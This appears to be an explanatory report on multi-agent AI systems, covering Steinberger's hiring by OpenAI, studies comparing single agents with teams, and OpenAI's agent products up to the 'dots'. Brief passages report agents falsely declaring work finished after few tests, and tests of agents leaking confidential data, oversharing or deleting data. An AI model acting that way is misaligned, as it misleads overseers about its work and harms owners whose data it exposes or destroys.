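The four friends' agents and the restaurant's agent could arrange the whole evening, with Anna's agent as coordinator. Her agent asks the other three for free evenings and dietary needs. They check their owners' calendars and send an answer such as "Thursday or Friday, no nuts", without sharing the calendars. Everyone is free on Thursday, so Anna's agent asks the restaurant's agent for a table at half past seven. The restaurant's agent offers eight o'clock and asks for a deposit. Anna approves the deposit, and her agent confirms the booking and sends the time to her friends' agents.

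A coordinator of this kind has less power than an orchestrator. It can ask Clara's agent for a date but can't order the agent to accept one.

Alternatively, every agent could talk to every other. With five agents, that makes 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 links, against 4 if everything goes through Anna's agent. Suppose the agents use each link once, and each exchange succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others:

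- all 10 links succeed with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%;
- all 4 links succeed with probability 0.98⁴, or about 92%.

The 98% figure is illustrative. The gap grows quickly as the group gets larger. Ten agents that all connect to one another have 45 links, and all 45 succeed only about 40% of the time, compared with 83% for the nine links needed when one agent coordinates the others.

The calculation makes the coordinator look better than it should, because it assumes that the dinner fails if any link fails. If the agents can relay messages for one another, a group with all 10 links stays connected after losing any three of them, whereas a single failure in a group with 4 links cuts somebody off.

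The coordinator is also a single point of failure. If Anna's agent crashes, nobody books the table. If it misreads Clara's message about her nut allergy, no other agent can notice the mistake, because none of them has seen the message. It also learns everyone's availability, which makes it a good target for an attacker. In this example, the advantage over 10 links disappears if the coordinator works less than about 89% of the time.

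Real failures are also not independent. If all five agents run on the same company's model, one outage can stop them all, and they may all misunderstand a sentence in the same way.

### What Steinberger had in mind

Steinberger shared Altman's idea of interacting agents. He left it out of his announcement but had discussed it publicly a week earlier, in an interview that the start-up investor Y Combinator released on 7 February, *OpenClaw And The Future Of Personal AI Agents* (2026). Asked about bots dealing with other bots, he called it "a natural next step" and gave the example of a restaurant. "My bot will reach out to the restaurant bot and do the ..." he said, according to the transcript in OpenClaw Tutorials' *OpenClaw Interview*. He said that if an old-fashioned restaurant did not like bots, his agent would hire a person to phone it or stand in line.

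This best fits the second meaning, agents of different owners dealing with each other. It would also need some of the third if his agent had never dealt with the restaurant before. He also suggested to Fridman that an agent should have an allowance of perhaps $100 to spend on solving its owner's problems. He wanted agents to have their own social media accounts, clearly marked so that nobody mistook the agents for their owners.

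In the Y Combinator interview he also imagined having several agents of his own, one for work, one for private life and perhaps one for whatever fell between them. He suggested that perhaps AI should specialise, as people do in human society. One person could not make an iPhone or go to space, and might not even manage to find food, but groups can do these things because their members specialise.

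The comparison is useful but imperfect. People specialise largely because it takes years to learn a trade, whereas a single language model already contains some knowledge of most trades, and a person's agents may all run on the same model. A better reason to have separate agents for work and private life is to keep their memories and permissions separate. Steinberger presented his vision as speculation, adding that "we're so early" and that much of it might not work.

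Steinberger was more sceptical about orchestrators, at least for writing software. He told Fridman that people who tried to automate a whole project with them lost "style, love, that human touch", because his own ideas about a program changed as he built and tested it. When he ran several coding agents at once, he gave one a large feature, another an experiment and others small bugs, and coordinated them himself. He described elaborate arrangements of agents as a trap that enthusiasts fall into before returning to short, simple prompts. He had nonetheless made OpenClaw able to start other coding agents, and he enjoyed watching his own assistant, which he called "a little bit bossy", tell Codex who was in charge.

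In Fridman's interview, Steinberger also described wanting to tell his agent to remind him about a dinner and invite two friends. The agent would send the friends a WhatsApp message. This takes only one agent, because the friends can reply themselves.

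## When do several agents do better than one?

Several agents tend to do better than one when a task splits into parts that don't depend on each other, such as searches of many different sources, and worse when each step depends on the one before. They also use more tokens, so some of their advantage may come from extra computation that a single agent could have used too. Few researchers have compared them using the same amount of computation, which would be the fairest test.

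### Anthropic's research system

The best-known result in favour of several agents comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. In Claude's Research feature, an orchestrator plans a search, starts three to five subagents that search in parallel, and combines what they find. On Anthropic's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. This is a relative gain, such as a rise from 40% to 76%, and Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores.

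One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The team succeeded by dividing up the work. This task suits a team unusually well because agents can look up each company's directors independently.

Anthropic also reported that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses roughly 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent if the tasks are similar. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems succeed largely because they can use enough tokens to solve a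 hard problem.

But a single agent can't always make good use of the same number of tokens. Claude's input was limited to 200,000 tokens at the time, and each subagent had its own limit. This persuaded Willison, who had been sceptical of running several prompts when one good prompt would usually do.

The system needed a lot of adjustment because early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions and the agents distracted one another with updates. Anthropic also warned, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does.

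### Comparisons with equal budgets

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of using more computation. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and agent arrangement. They kept the tools and prompts the same and aimed to keep computation equal. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

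The table gives average success rates for one agent and for two of the four team arrangements. The independent agents did not communicate, and a program simply joined their answers.

| Test | Kind of work | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
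| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Terminal-Bench | Typed computer commands | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

On the financial tasks, one agent could study official filings while another read the news and a third looked at a company's operations. This gave the team with an orchestrator a relative gain of 80.8%. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the materials and made it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although any one agent could do both instantly.

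In a third arrangement, agents debated one another directly. This arrangement did best on Workbench (66.4%) and BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%), but the gains were small. Across all tests and team arrangements, using several agents changed performance by an average of −0.3%, so the choice of task mattered far more than whether to use a team. The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are especially uncertain because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each.

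They also proposed a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. It fits most of the table, except for the debating agents' gain on Workbench. The statistical support is weaker than they suggest. In their strictest checks, the single agent's score still predicted success in general, but its effect on the benefit of adding agents, which is what the rule describes, did not hold up.

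They report that, compared with a single agent, errors were "amplified" 17.2 times with independent agents, 7.8 times with debating agents and 4.4 times with teams that had an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the records of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The systems failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, which already fails about half the time and so could not fail 17 times as often. The ranking is still informative. An orchestrator can catch a subagent's mistake before it reaches the final answer, whereas nothing checked the independent agents' work.

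The paper's token figures are hard to reconcile. Kim and colleagues say that all the systems had the same total reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. But they also report that a single agent achieved 3.1 times as much success per token as a team with an orchestrator, even though the two had almost the same average success rate. The team must then have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favored teams, which strengthens the evidence for their losses and weakens the evidence for their gain in finance.

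Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly by giving a single agent as many reasoning tokens as a whole team had to share. They compared the single agent with five kinds of team, using Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. The questions needed several linked facts, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it.

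With 500 tokens per question, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the teams between 31% and 38%. With only 100 tokens, a team of debaters scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but neither had room for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked like an exception on one of the two sets of questions, where a team scored 66.0% and the single agent 60.0%. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini did not follow the budget reliably, and that splitting the work into several requests could produce more reasoning under the same nominal budget.

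They also gave a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team writes from *C*. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material they came from:

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The lowest possible error rate using *C* is therefore no higher than that using *M*. An agent that has *C* could always write the team's messages itself and then answer exactly as the team would.

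The proof assumes an agent that makes perfect use of everything in its input. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered inputs, so a team that filters the material first may do better. The proof also does not cover subagents that fetch new material, because their messages can include facts that the single agent never saw. Anthropic's result is therefore compatible with the proof.

Both comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do. Better models leave less room for a team to improve on a single agent, but they may also be better at delegating. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that developers would train agents for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate prompts. If developers do this, experiments with older models may understate how well teams can do.

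The best team size is also unsettled. Kim and colleagues concluded that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest when about eight agents built applications together. But total token use kept rising as the team grew, and low token use per agent doesn't show that eight agents produce the best results.

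### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems that used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With six human experts, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor instructions or design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. A single agent can also make some of these mistakes, such as repeating a step or losing track of the conversation. The study is therefore more useful for fixing a multi-agent system than as evidence that one agent would have succeeded.

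Discussion among agents does not always fix mistakes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed runs in medicine, coding, finance and other fields. Most of the problems were in correcting errors and reaching a decision, not in the first round of answers. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. For example, if two agents say that a restaurant opens on Mondays and a third has correctly read that it doesn't, the third may switch to their answer. Because the researchers looked only at failed runs, they could not measure how often discussion corrected a wrong answer.

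Many practical faults have little to do with conversation between agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports that 63% of the failures collected from GitHub fell outside the 14 kinds. The collected failures included problems with building, connecting and maintaining the software.

Agents with different owners can fail in further ways, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026). An action that serves one owner can fail another. For example, if Ben's agent refuses Wednesday without mentioning his job interview, it protects his privacy, but Anna's agent can't tell whether Wednesday evening might still work. None of the experiments with equal budgets tested this kind of interaction, where a single agent with access to everything may not be acceptable.

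### The argument over shared context

The strongest early case for a single agent came from Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In "Don't Build Multi-Agents", published in June 2025, he used the example of copying Flappy Bird, a simple phone game, with one subagent making the background and another making the bird. Neither sees the other's work, so the two parts may not match. Floyd explains in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that giving both subagents the full request does not solve the problem. The request leaves many details open, and each subagent has to settle them for itself.

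In *Context Engineering*, Antonelli (2025) quotes the two principles Yan drew from this. The first is that agents should share the full record of their work, not just individual messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and these decisions cause trouble when they conflict. A single agent avoids most such conflicts because it can see what it has already decided. In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a discussion with Yan, the interviewer compares handing work between agents to a game of telephone.

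LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* suggested that Yan's argument and Anthropic's results are compatible because reading is easier to divide among agents than writing. Two subagents that read some of the same websites waste some tokens, but two that edit the same program may produce code that doesn't work together. In Claude's Research feature, the subagents mostly gather information and one agent writes the final report.

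Anthropic's later advice was much closer to Yan's. *Building multi-agent systems* recommends starting with one agent, and describes teams that spent months on elaborate systems before finding that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well. In one experiment, agents acting as planner, programmer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the information it requires, so the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests.

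According to the guide, several agents consistently do better than one in three situations: when irrelevant material clutters a single agent's input, when parts of the work can run in parallel, and when specialised agents can each use a smaller set of tools. The guide also favours a separate agent for checking finished work, since a checker needs to know what the result should do but not how another agent produced it. The checker can still declare success too early, after running only one or two tests.

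Cognition changed its position too. In April 2026, it announced on X that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. A summary on the website gu-log describes three arrangements. In one, an agent reviews code without seeing the conversation that produced it. In another, Devin can consult a different company's model, and in the third, a manager divides up larger jobs. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. A fair test of the separate reviewer would also need to measure how many bugs Devin finds when it reviews its own work.

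Yan kept the core of his earlier argument, because only one agent at a time makes changes while the others advise. By spring 2026, he and Anthropic disagreed less about how to design these systems than the title of his original essay implied.

### When a team pays for itself

If a single agent's research report costs $1 in tokens, a team's report would cost about $3.75 by Anthropic's 2025 figures, so it would have to be worth at least $2.75 more. In Anthropic's later guide, teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks, so the team's report would have to be worth between $2 and $9 more. An analyst paid $100 an hour earns $9 in less than six minutes, so even a modest improvement could justify the cost. For a personal agent that runs all day, the 3.75 multiplier would raise a monthly bill of $100 to $375.

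The required value is higher if the result is useful only when it is right. Let *V* be the value of a correct result, *c* the cost of one agent's attempt and *k* the number of times more that a team costs. If one agent succeeds with probability *p*₁ and the team with probability *p*₂, the team pays for itself when:

*V* × (*p*₂ − *p*₁) > (*k* − 1) × *c*

In Kim and colleagues' financial analysis tests, the team succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%, a difference of 28.2 percentage points. If a single agent's attempt costs $1 and the team's costs $3.75, a correct answer must be worth at least $2.75 ÷ 0.282, or about $10, to justify using the team. For finding information across websites, the best team's advantage is only 2.9 points, which raises the threshold to about $95. For the Minecraft tasks, using the team is never worthwhile because it costs more and succeeds less often.

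These thresholds are rough because they combine success rates from one study with costs from another company's system. They also assume every token costs the same, but Anthropic saved money by giving its subagents a cheaper model.

A fairer comparison would give the single agent more than one attempt. Three attempts at the financial task would cost $3, less than the team's $3.75. If each had an independent 34.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.651³, or about 72%, compared with the team's 63.1%. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because an agent that misunderstands a question once is likely to misunderstand it again. The user would also have to identify the correct answer among the three. Good tests often make this easy for code, but checking a financial analysis may take as long as doing it.

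## Where did the hire fit in OpenAI's plans for agents?

OpenAI had been developing multi-agent software for more than a year when it hired Steinberger. In the two weeks before Altman's post, it launched an app for supervising several coding agents and a platform for companies to manage many agents. Both were for work, while OpenAI's agents for the general public still worked alone. It had not designed any product for one person's agent to deal with another person's.

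### From Operator to Frontier

| Product | Launch | What it could do | One agent or several? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | Use websites in its own browser, for example to order groceries | One for each task |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | Search the web for 5 to 30 minutes and write a report | One |
| Agents SDK | 11 March 2025 | Help programmers build agents that pass work to one another | Several |
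| Codex, cloud version | 16 May 2025 | Write and fix software | Several, on separate tasks |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Browse, do research, run code and make slides | One |
| AgentKit | 6 October 2025 | Help companies design and test agents, partly by arranging boxes on a screen | Several |
| Codex app | 2 February 2026 | Supervise coding agents and schedule their work | Several |
| Frontier | 5 February 2026 | Give a company's agents shared information, identities and permissions | Several, from different makers |

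Operator could do several tasks at once, but only in separate conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) gives the example of ordering a personalised mug in one conversation while booking a campsite in another, so the agents had no reason to exchange messages. Operator also had trouble managing calendars, a serious weakness for a personal assistant.

When OpenAI launched deep research ten days after Operator, it already planned to combine the two, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). The result was ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that people had been giving Operator jobs that suited deep research better. OpenAI gave a single agent both sets of tools and a virtual computer to use them on, rather than having an orchestrator send each job to the right specialist. Users could ask the agent to plan and book a dinner party. Steinberger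 later imagined his bot handling this kind of errand by negotiating with a restaurant's bot.

OpenAI used parallel runs to raise the agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. It ran the agent up to eight times on each question and kept the answer in which the agent expressed the most confidence. The score rose from 41.6% to 44.4%, a modest gain for up to eight times the computation. The runs shared no information, so this was closer to giving one agent several tries than to using a team.

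Programmers got multi-agent tools much earlier. The Agents SDK, a free toolkit, improved on a 2024 experiment called Swarm. Its main multi-agent feature was the "handoff", in which one agent transfers control to another. The sample program in OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) has a "triage" agent that reads a customer's message and passes the conversation to either a shopping assistant or an agent that can submit refunds.

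AgentKit included Agent Builder, which let people draw multi-agent workflows instead of programming them. In a June 2026 update to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), OpenAI announced that Agent Builder would close on 30 November. OpenAI was giving up the diagrams but continuing multi-agent work, recommending the Agents SDK to customers who wanted to keep their workflows as code and Workspace Agents in ChatGPT to those who preferred to give instructions in ordinary language.

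Codex began as a command-line program in April 2025. A month later, *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented a version that ran on OpenAI's servers and could work on many tasks in parallel. OpenAI promised that its February 2026 desktop app would move users from working with one coding agent to "supervising coordinated teams of agents". Each agent had its own thread and could work on its own copy of the code to avoid overwriting other agents' changes. The user still did much of the coordinating, as Steinberger did when he ran several coding agents on OpenClaw. A single agent apparently built OpenAI's showpiece for the app, a racing game with eight tracks, acting as designer, programmer and tester and using more than 7 million tokens.

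The app could also run jobs on a schedule. OpenAI planned to let outside events start these jobs on its servers, so Codex could work continuously even when the user's computer was off. It announced this plan 13 days before the hire, when OpenClaw was already famous.

Frontier came closest to Altman's phrase about agents "interacting with each other". It connected a company's databases and applications so that all its agents could draw on the same information, which OpenAI (2026) said would help them "operate and communicate effectively". The agents could come from OpenAI, the customer or other suppliers. But they all worked for the same company, so Frontier did not address the harder problem of agents whose owners want different things. At first, only a limited set of customers could use it.

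OpenAI was therefore already pursuing multi-agent systems and planning agents that run continuously before it hired Steinberger. It would probably have released further multi-agent products even without him, so their release alone would not show that his ideas had become "core". His experience was more distinctive in personal agents, where OpenAI had accomplished less. ChatGPT agent could repeat a task on a schedule, but it mostly waited for requests, and it asked users to take over the browser when a website needed a login.

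### The business case

OpenAI's main argument for Frontier was that its models could do much more than customers were using them for. OpenAI called this the "opportunity gap" and blamed the way companies set up their agents. An agent that cannot see sales records or support tickets lacks the information to do its job, and each such agent makes the company's systems more complicated. OpenAI proposed treating agents somewhat like new employees, with training, feedback and limits on what they may access. The argument served OpenAI's interests because it had a platform to sell, but the problem it described is real.

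Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, gave a similar reason from her time running the grocery delivery company Instacart. Her teams spent months connecting each AI tool they bought, and the tools still "weren't integrated or talking to one another". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*, also reported investors' fears for companies such as Salesforce, which charge for each employee who uses their software. Simo insisted that OpenAI wanted to work with such companies, not displace them, but customers could still pay for fewer accounts if agents did the work without anyone logging in.

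Agents also give OpenAI more to charge for. In a later account of its business, OpenAI wrote that subscriptions and charges based on use let customers "spend more as they find more value". It also said that better models make more jobs worth doing, such as fixing a process that once took too much of a specialist's time. As an example, OpenAI reported that its own research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. This figure measures how much work the agents did, and is weak evidence of how much of it was useful.

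Competition was another reason. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) described Frontier as a bigger push into business services while rivals were gaining business customers. Anthropic had launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office software, the month before.

Most of these arguments concern businesses, but OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux made the case for a mass-market agent. He told Fortune (2026) in March that an agent that writes code can also operate other software, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. If OpenAI could make this safe for people without technical skills, he said, it could "bring the power of coding agents to billions of users". Steinberger had a similar aim, to build an agent his mother could use, and it depended on solving the same safety problem.

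### Codex moves into ChatGPT

OpenAI spent the next few months turning Codex into a more general assistant. According to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), the April update let Codex operate the user's computer, remember preferences and take on ongoing work. OpenClaw could do all of this too. The similarity is weak evidence of Steinberger's influence, because OpenAI had announced part of the plan before he joined.

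By 2 June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as at the desktop app's launch. About 20% were what OpenAI called "knowledge workers", people who used it for reports, spreadsheets and other office work. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers.

In July, OpenAI merged Codex into its desktop ChatGPT app and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that extended Codex's approach to office tasks. It also retired its web browser, Atlas, which it had presented five months earlier as one of the places where people would work with Frontier's agents. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* called the merger confusing. But OpenAI had done much the same with Operator, which began on a separate website and later became part of ChatGPT. At the end of September,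 OpenAI added always-on agents, called dots, to ChatGPT.

Simo told staff on the day of the July launch that she planned to step down because her chronic illness, postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, had worsened. She had joined less than a year earlier and would stay on as an adviser. OpenAI was losing the executive in charge of its applications just as it was combining them, and several other senior people had already left that year.

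### Who was using agents

The best figures on adoption come from OpenAI's own study of Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's staff with outside users on business accounts and on personal ones. The table gives the study's results, along with a staff figure of nearly 98% that The Next Web took from the same study.

| | OpenAI staff | Organisational users | Individual users |
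|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex | nearly 98% | 17.3% | under 1% |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |

The outside figures in the first row are shares of people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days. They exclude employees who used neither, so Codex reached less than 17.3% of the whole workforce at these organisations. Under 1% of individual users used Codex, but that group includes people with free accounts, and the share among paying subscribers was probably higher. The data end on 11 June 2026, before ChatGPT Work and dots, and the gap may have narrowed since.

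Codex use in organisations started from just above 0% in August 2025, when about 40% of OpenAI's staff already used it, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

Outside OpenAI, Codex's share of tokens is much higher than its share of users because the people who use it use it heavily. Among individuals, fewer than 1% used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of output tokens. The average Codex user must have generated at least 20 times as many tokens there as the average individual generated in ChatGPT. A few heavy users can also dominate a group's total. Codex produced 88.3% of the combined tokens for engineers at outside organisations, but 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. Token shares also exaggerate how much people's habits have changed, because an agent may write thousands of lines of code that nobody reads.

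The Next Web noted that OpenAI controls all the data and profits from Codex. Axios described the report as coming from OpenAI and three universities, but two of the professors worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI. The low figures for outside users are still fairly credible, since OpenAI had little reason to understate them.

### What the gap means for an agent for everyone

Better models alone would probably not close the gap. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. OpenAI's staff had no limits on use, knew the technology well and could learn from colleagues, but the legal and recruiting departments barely used Codex in January 2026. Codex's share of their output tokens reached about 20% by early April and 75% within another month, during a company-wide effort that included training sessions.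 Ordinary ChatGPT users don't have that training or colleagues who built the product.

Price does not explain the whole gap either. OpenAI opened Codex to free accounts in February, at least for a limited time, and most people still did not use it. Many may have thought it was just for programming, as it originally was. Moving its abilities into ChatGPT should help with that, but people still need a task they would trust an agent to do.

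OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers among individual users rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. But total use was still under 1%, so the increase mostly reflects how few non-developers there were at the start.

The figures offer even less support for an "extremely multi-agent" future. In the week before 11 June, 36.1% of individual Codex users ran at least two agents at once, which Johnston and colleagues defined as work overlapping for more than 30 seconds in separate threads. Since fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex at all, fewer than 0.4% ran even two agents at once. For organisational users, the same calculation gives at most 5.6%. Inside OpenAI, by contrast, 28.6% of Codex users ran five or more at once at some point in the week. These agents did not necessarily communicate, and many may have been doing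 unrelated jobs for the same person.

Cost is a further obstacle. If every individual user had used Codex as heavily as its existing users did, OpenAI would have had to generate at least 17 times as many output tokens for individuals. Newcomers would probably use it less, and tokens get cheaper, but an agent that works all day for people on free accounts is still much more expensive to provide than a chatbot. OpenAI had rationed agents before, limiting most paying users to 40 messages a month when it launched ChatGPT agent.

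Other people may also object to dealing with someone's agent. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 1 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that many of its employees had connected ChatGPT to Slack, the workplace chat service. He said that staff, who were among the people most used to agents, really disliked getting requests for help from a coworker's ChatGPT, even when they would gladly have done the same work for the coworker. Steinberger's idea of having his agent invite two friends to dinner could meet the same reaction, unless the friends had their own agents to answer it.

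## Did multi-agent work become core to OpenAI's products?

By early December 2026, OpenAI's products ran several agents at once in more places than they had in February, but those agents nearly always worked for the same person. OpenAI's main new personal agent, the dot, could hand work to Codex and come back to it later. However, each user could have only one personal dot, and a single agent could do most of the everyday jobs OpenAI advertised for it.

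### What a dot is made of

A dot is an agent inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. Its owner names it, picks a fuzzy cartoon character for it, connects apps and sets goals. *Introducing dots*, OpenAI's launch post of 29 September, uses the slogan "built to handle everything".

At launch, dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. Greg Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra can also use the same applications as people, including those with no API (an interface made for other programs), according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. This more modest ability is the one that benefits a personal agent most. Operator was meant to do this in January 2025 but struggled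 even with calendars. OpenAI launched dots 26 days after releasing Astra, so the model's skill with computers probably had some influence on the timing.

The same skill reduces agents' need to deal with one another. Steinberger had imagined his bot negotiating with a restaurant's bot, but if an agent can fill in the restaurant's booking form, the restaurant doesn't need a bot.

Each dot has its own computer and browser in OpenAI's cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Because it runs in the cloud, it can keep working while its owner's laptop is closed. A mistake on the cloud computer is also less likely to damage the owner's files than one by OpenClaw, which runs on the user's machine. The dot can still do harm through any account its owner has connected.

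A new dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its owner. The owner can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams or a phone call. On 28 October, OpenAI also began letting some Pro subscribers in the United States text their dots through an outside company called Linq.

A dot also looks for work that nobody has given it. OpenAI calls this "proactive research", in which the dot reads connected apps with tools that cannot change anything (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). In OpenAI's offices, "A bug appears in Slack, and dots immediately start investigating." In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks whether the shop matches prices, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. OpenClaw's heartbeat had a similar purpose, but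 OpenClaw did not restrict those checks to reading.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Anna organises the volunteers for a school fair. She asks her dot to make a sign-up page and to tell her if anyone's shifts clash. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and the Chinese outlet 新智元's *OpenAI dots全面登陆手机，开口指挥Codex干活了* (2026) describe the abilities this would take. The request would go roughly like this:

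1. Anna's message reaches the dot, which has the same memory and connected apps whether she writes in ChatGPT or by text.
2. The dot gathers background. It can search her earlier ChatGPT conversations, and it reads the list of shifts in a connected spreadsheet.
3. It gives the sign-up page to Codex. If Codex built last year's page, the dot can continue that thread. Otherwise it starts a new one and writes out the task.
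4. Codex writes and tests the page in a separate workspace on OpenAI's servers.
5. Meanwhile, the dot compares the shifts and finds a parent who is due at two stalls at three o'clock.
6. It drafts a message to the parent and asks Anna to approve it.
7. Anna approves. The dot sends the message and gives her the finished page. It keeps watching for clashes until she removes the task from its list.

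The dot acts as an orchestrator here, and the Codex thread as its subagent. Dots could hand work to Codex from early on. According to 新智元, an update around 9 October made them better at judging whether to continue an old thread or open a new one, and which background to pass on. Returning to an old thread reduces the guesswork that Walden Yan had warned about, because the thread already contains the earlier decisions. If Anna decided last year that the page must never show children's surnames, Codex can find that decision in the old thread, but in a new one the dot would have to pass it on.

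According to the Japanese site oaoage's *dots* (2026), any work that Anna's dot starts in Codex or ChatGPT Work counts against her ordinary allowance at the normal rate, although OpenAI has temporarily raised the limits on using dots themselves. An owner with a small plan could therefore use up their Codex allowance without opening Codex. On 29 October, OpenAI made this less likely for its heaviest users by doubling the Work and Codex allowances on two of its three Pro plans.

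### What a dot may do without asking

OpenAI lets owners choose which apps a dot can reach and what it may do alone, and they can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, in which owners set their own preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. A dot needs permission to fill in a password, which it takes from 1Password or ChatGPT's password manager. Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can let a dot pay for things through ChatGPT Wallet, but they must approve every purchase.

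The approvals are the firmest of these protections because the dot waits for a person to agree before acting, which also makes it less than fully automatic. An early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he agreed. This was a good use of an approval because he understood the document and could check it quickly. But somebody who gets 30 such requests a day may stop reading them.

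OpenAI also reports that Astra makes fewer mistakes of this kind than other models. It tested Astra in difficult business situations where an agent might reveal confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By these figures, GPT-5.6 Sol produced them about 2.3 times as often as Claude Fable 5.1, so part of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the older model's poor results.

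Both percentages are relative, so the danger to an owner depends on the underlying error rate. If the older model made mistakes in 20% of the tests, for example, Astra made them in about 2%. At that rate, a dot that took ten risky actions a day would make about six mistakes a month. Ordinary errands should go better than tests designed to be hard, and OpenAI found that asking for confirmation and reviewing actions automatically reduced errors further. But an agent that works all day has many more chances to make mistakes than one that waits for a question.

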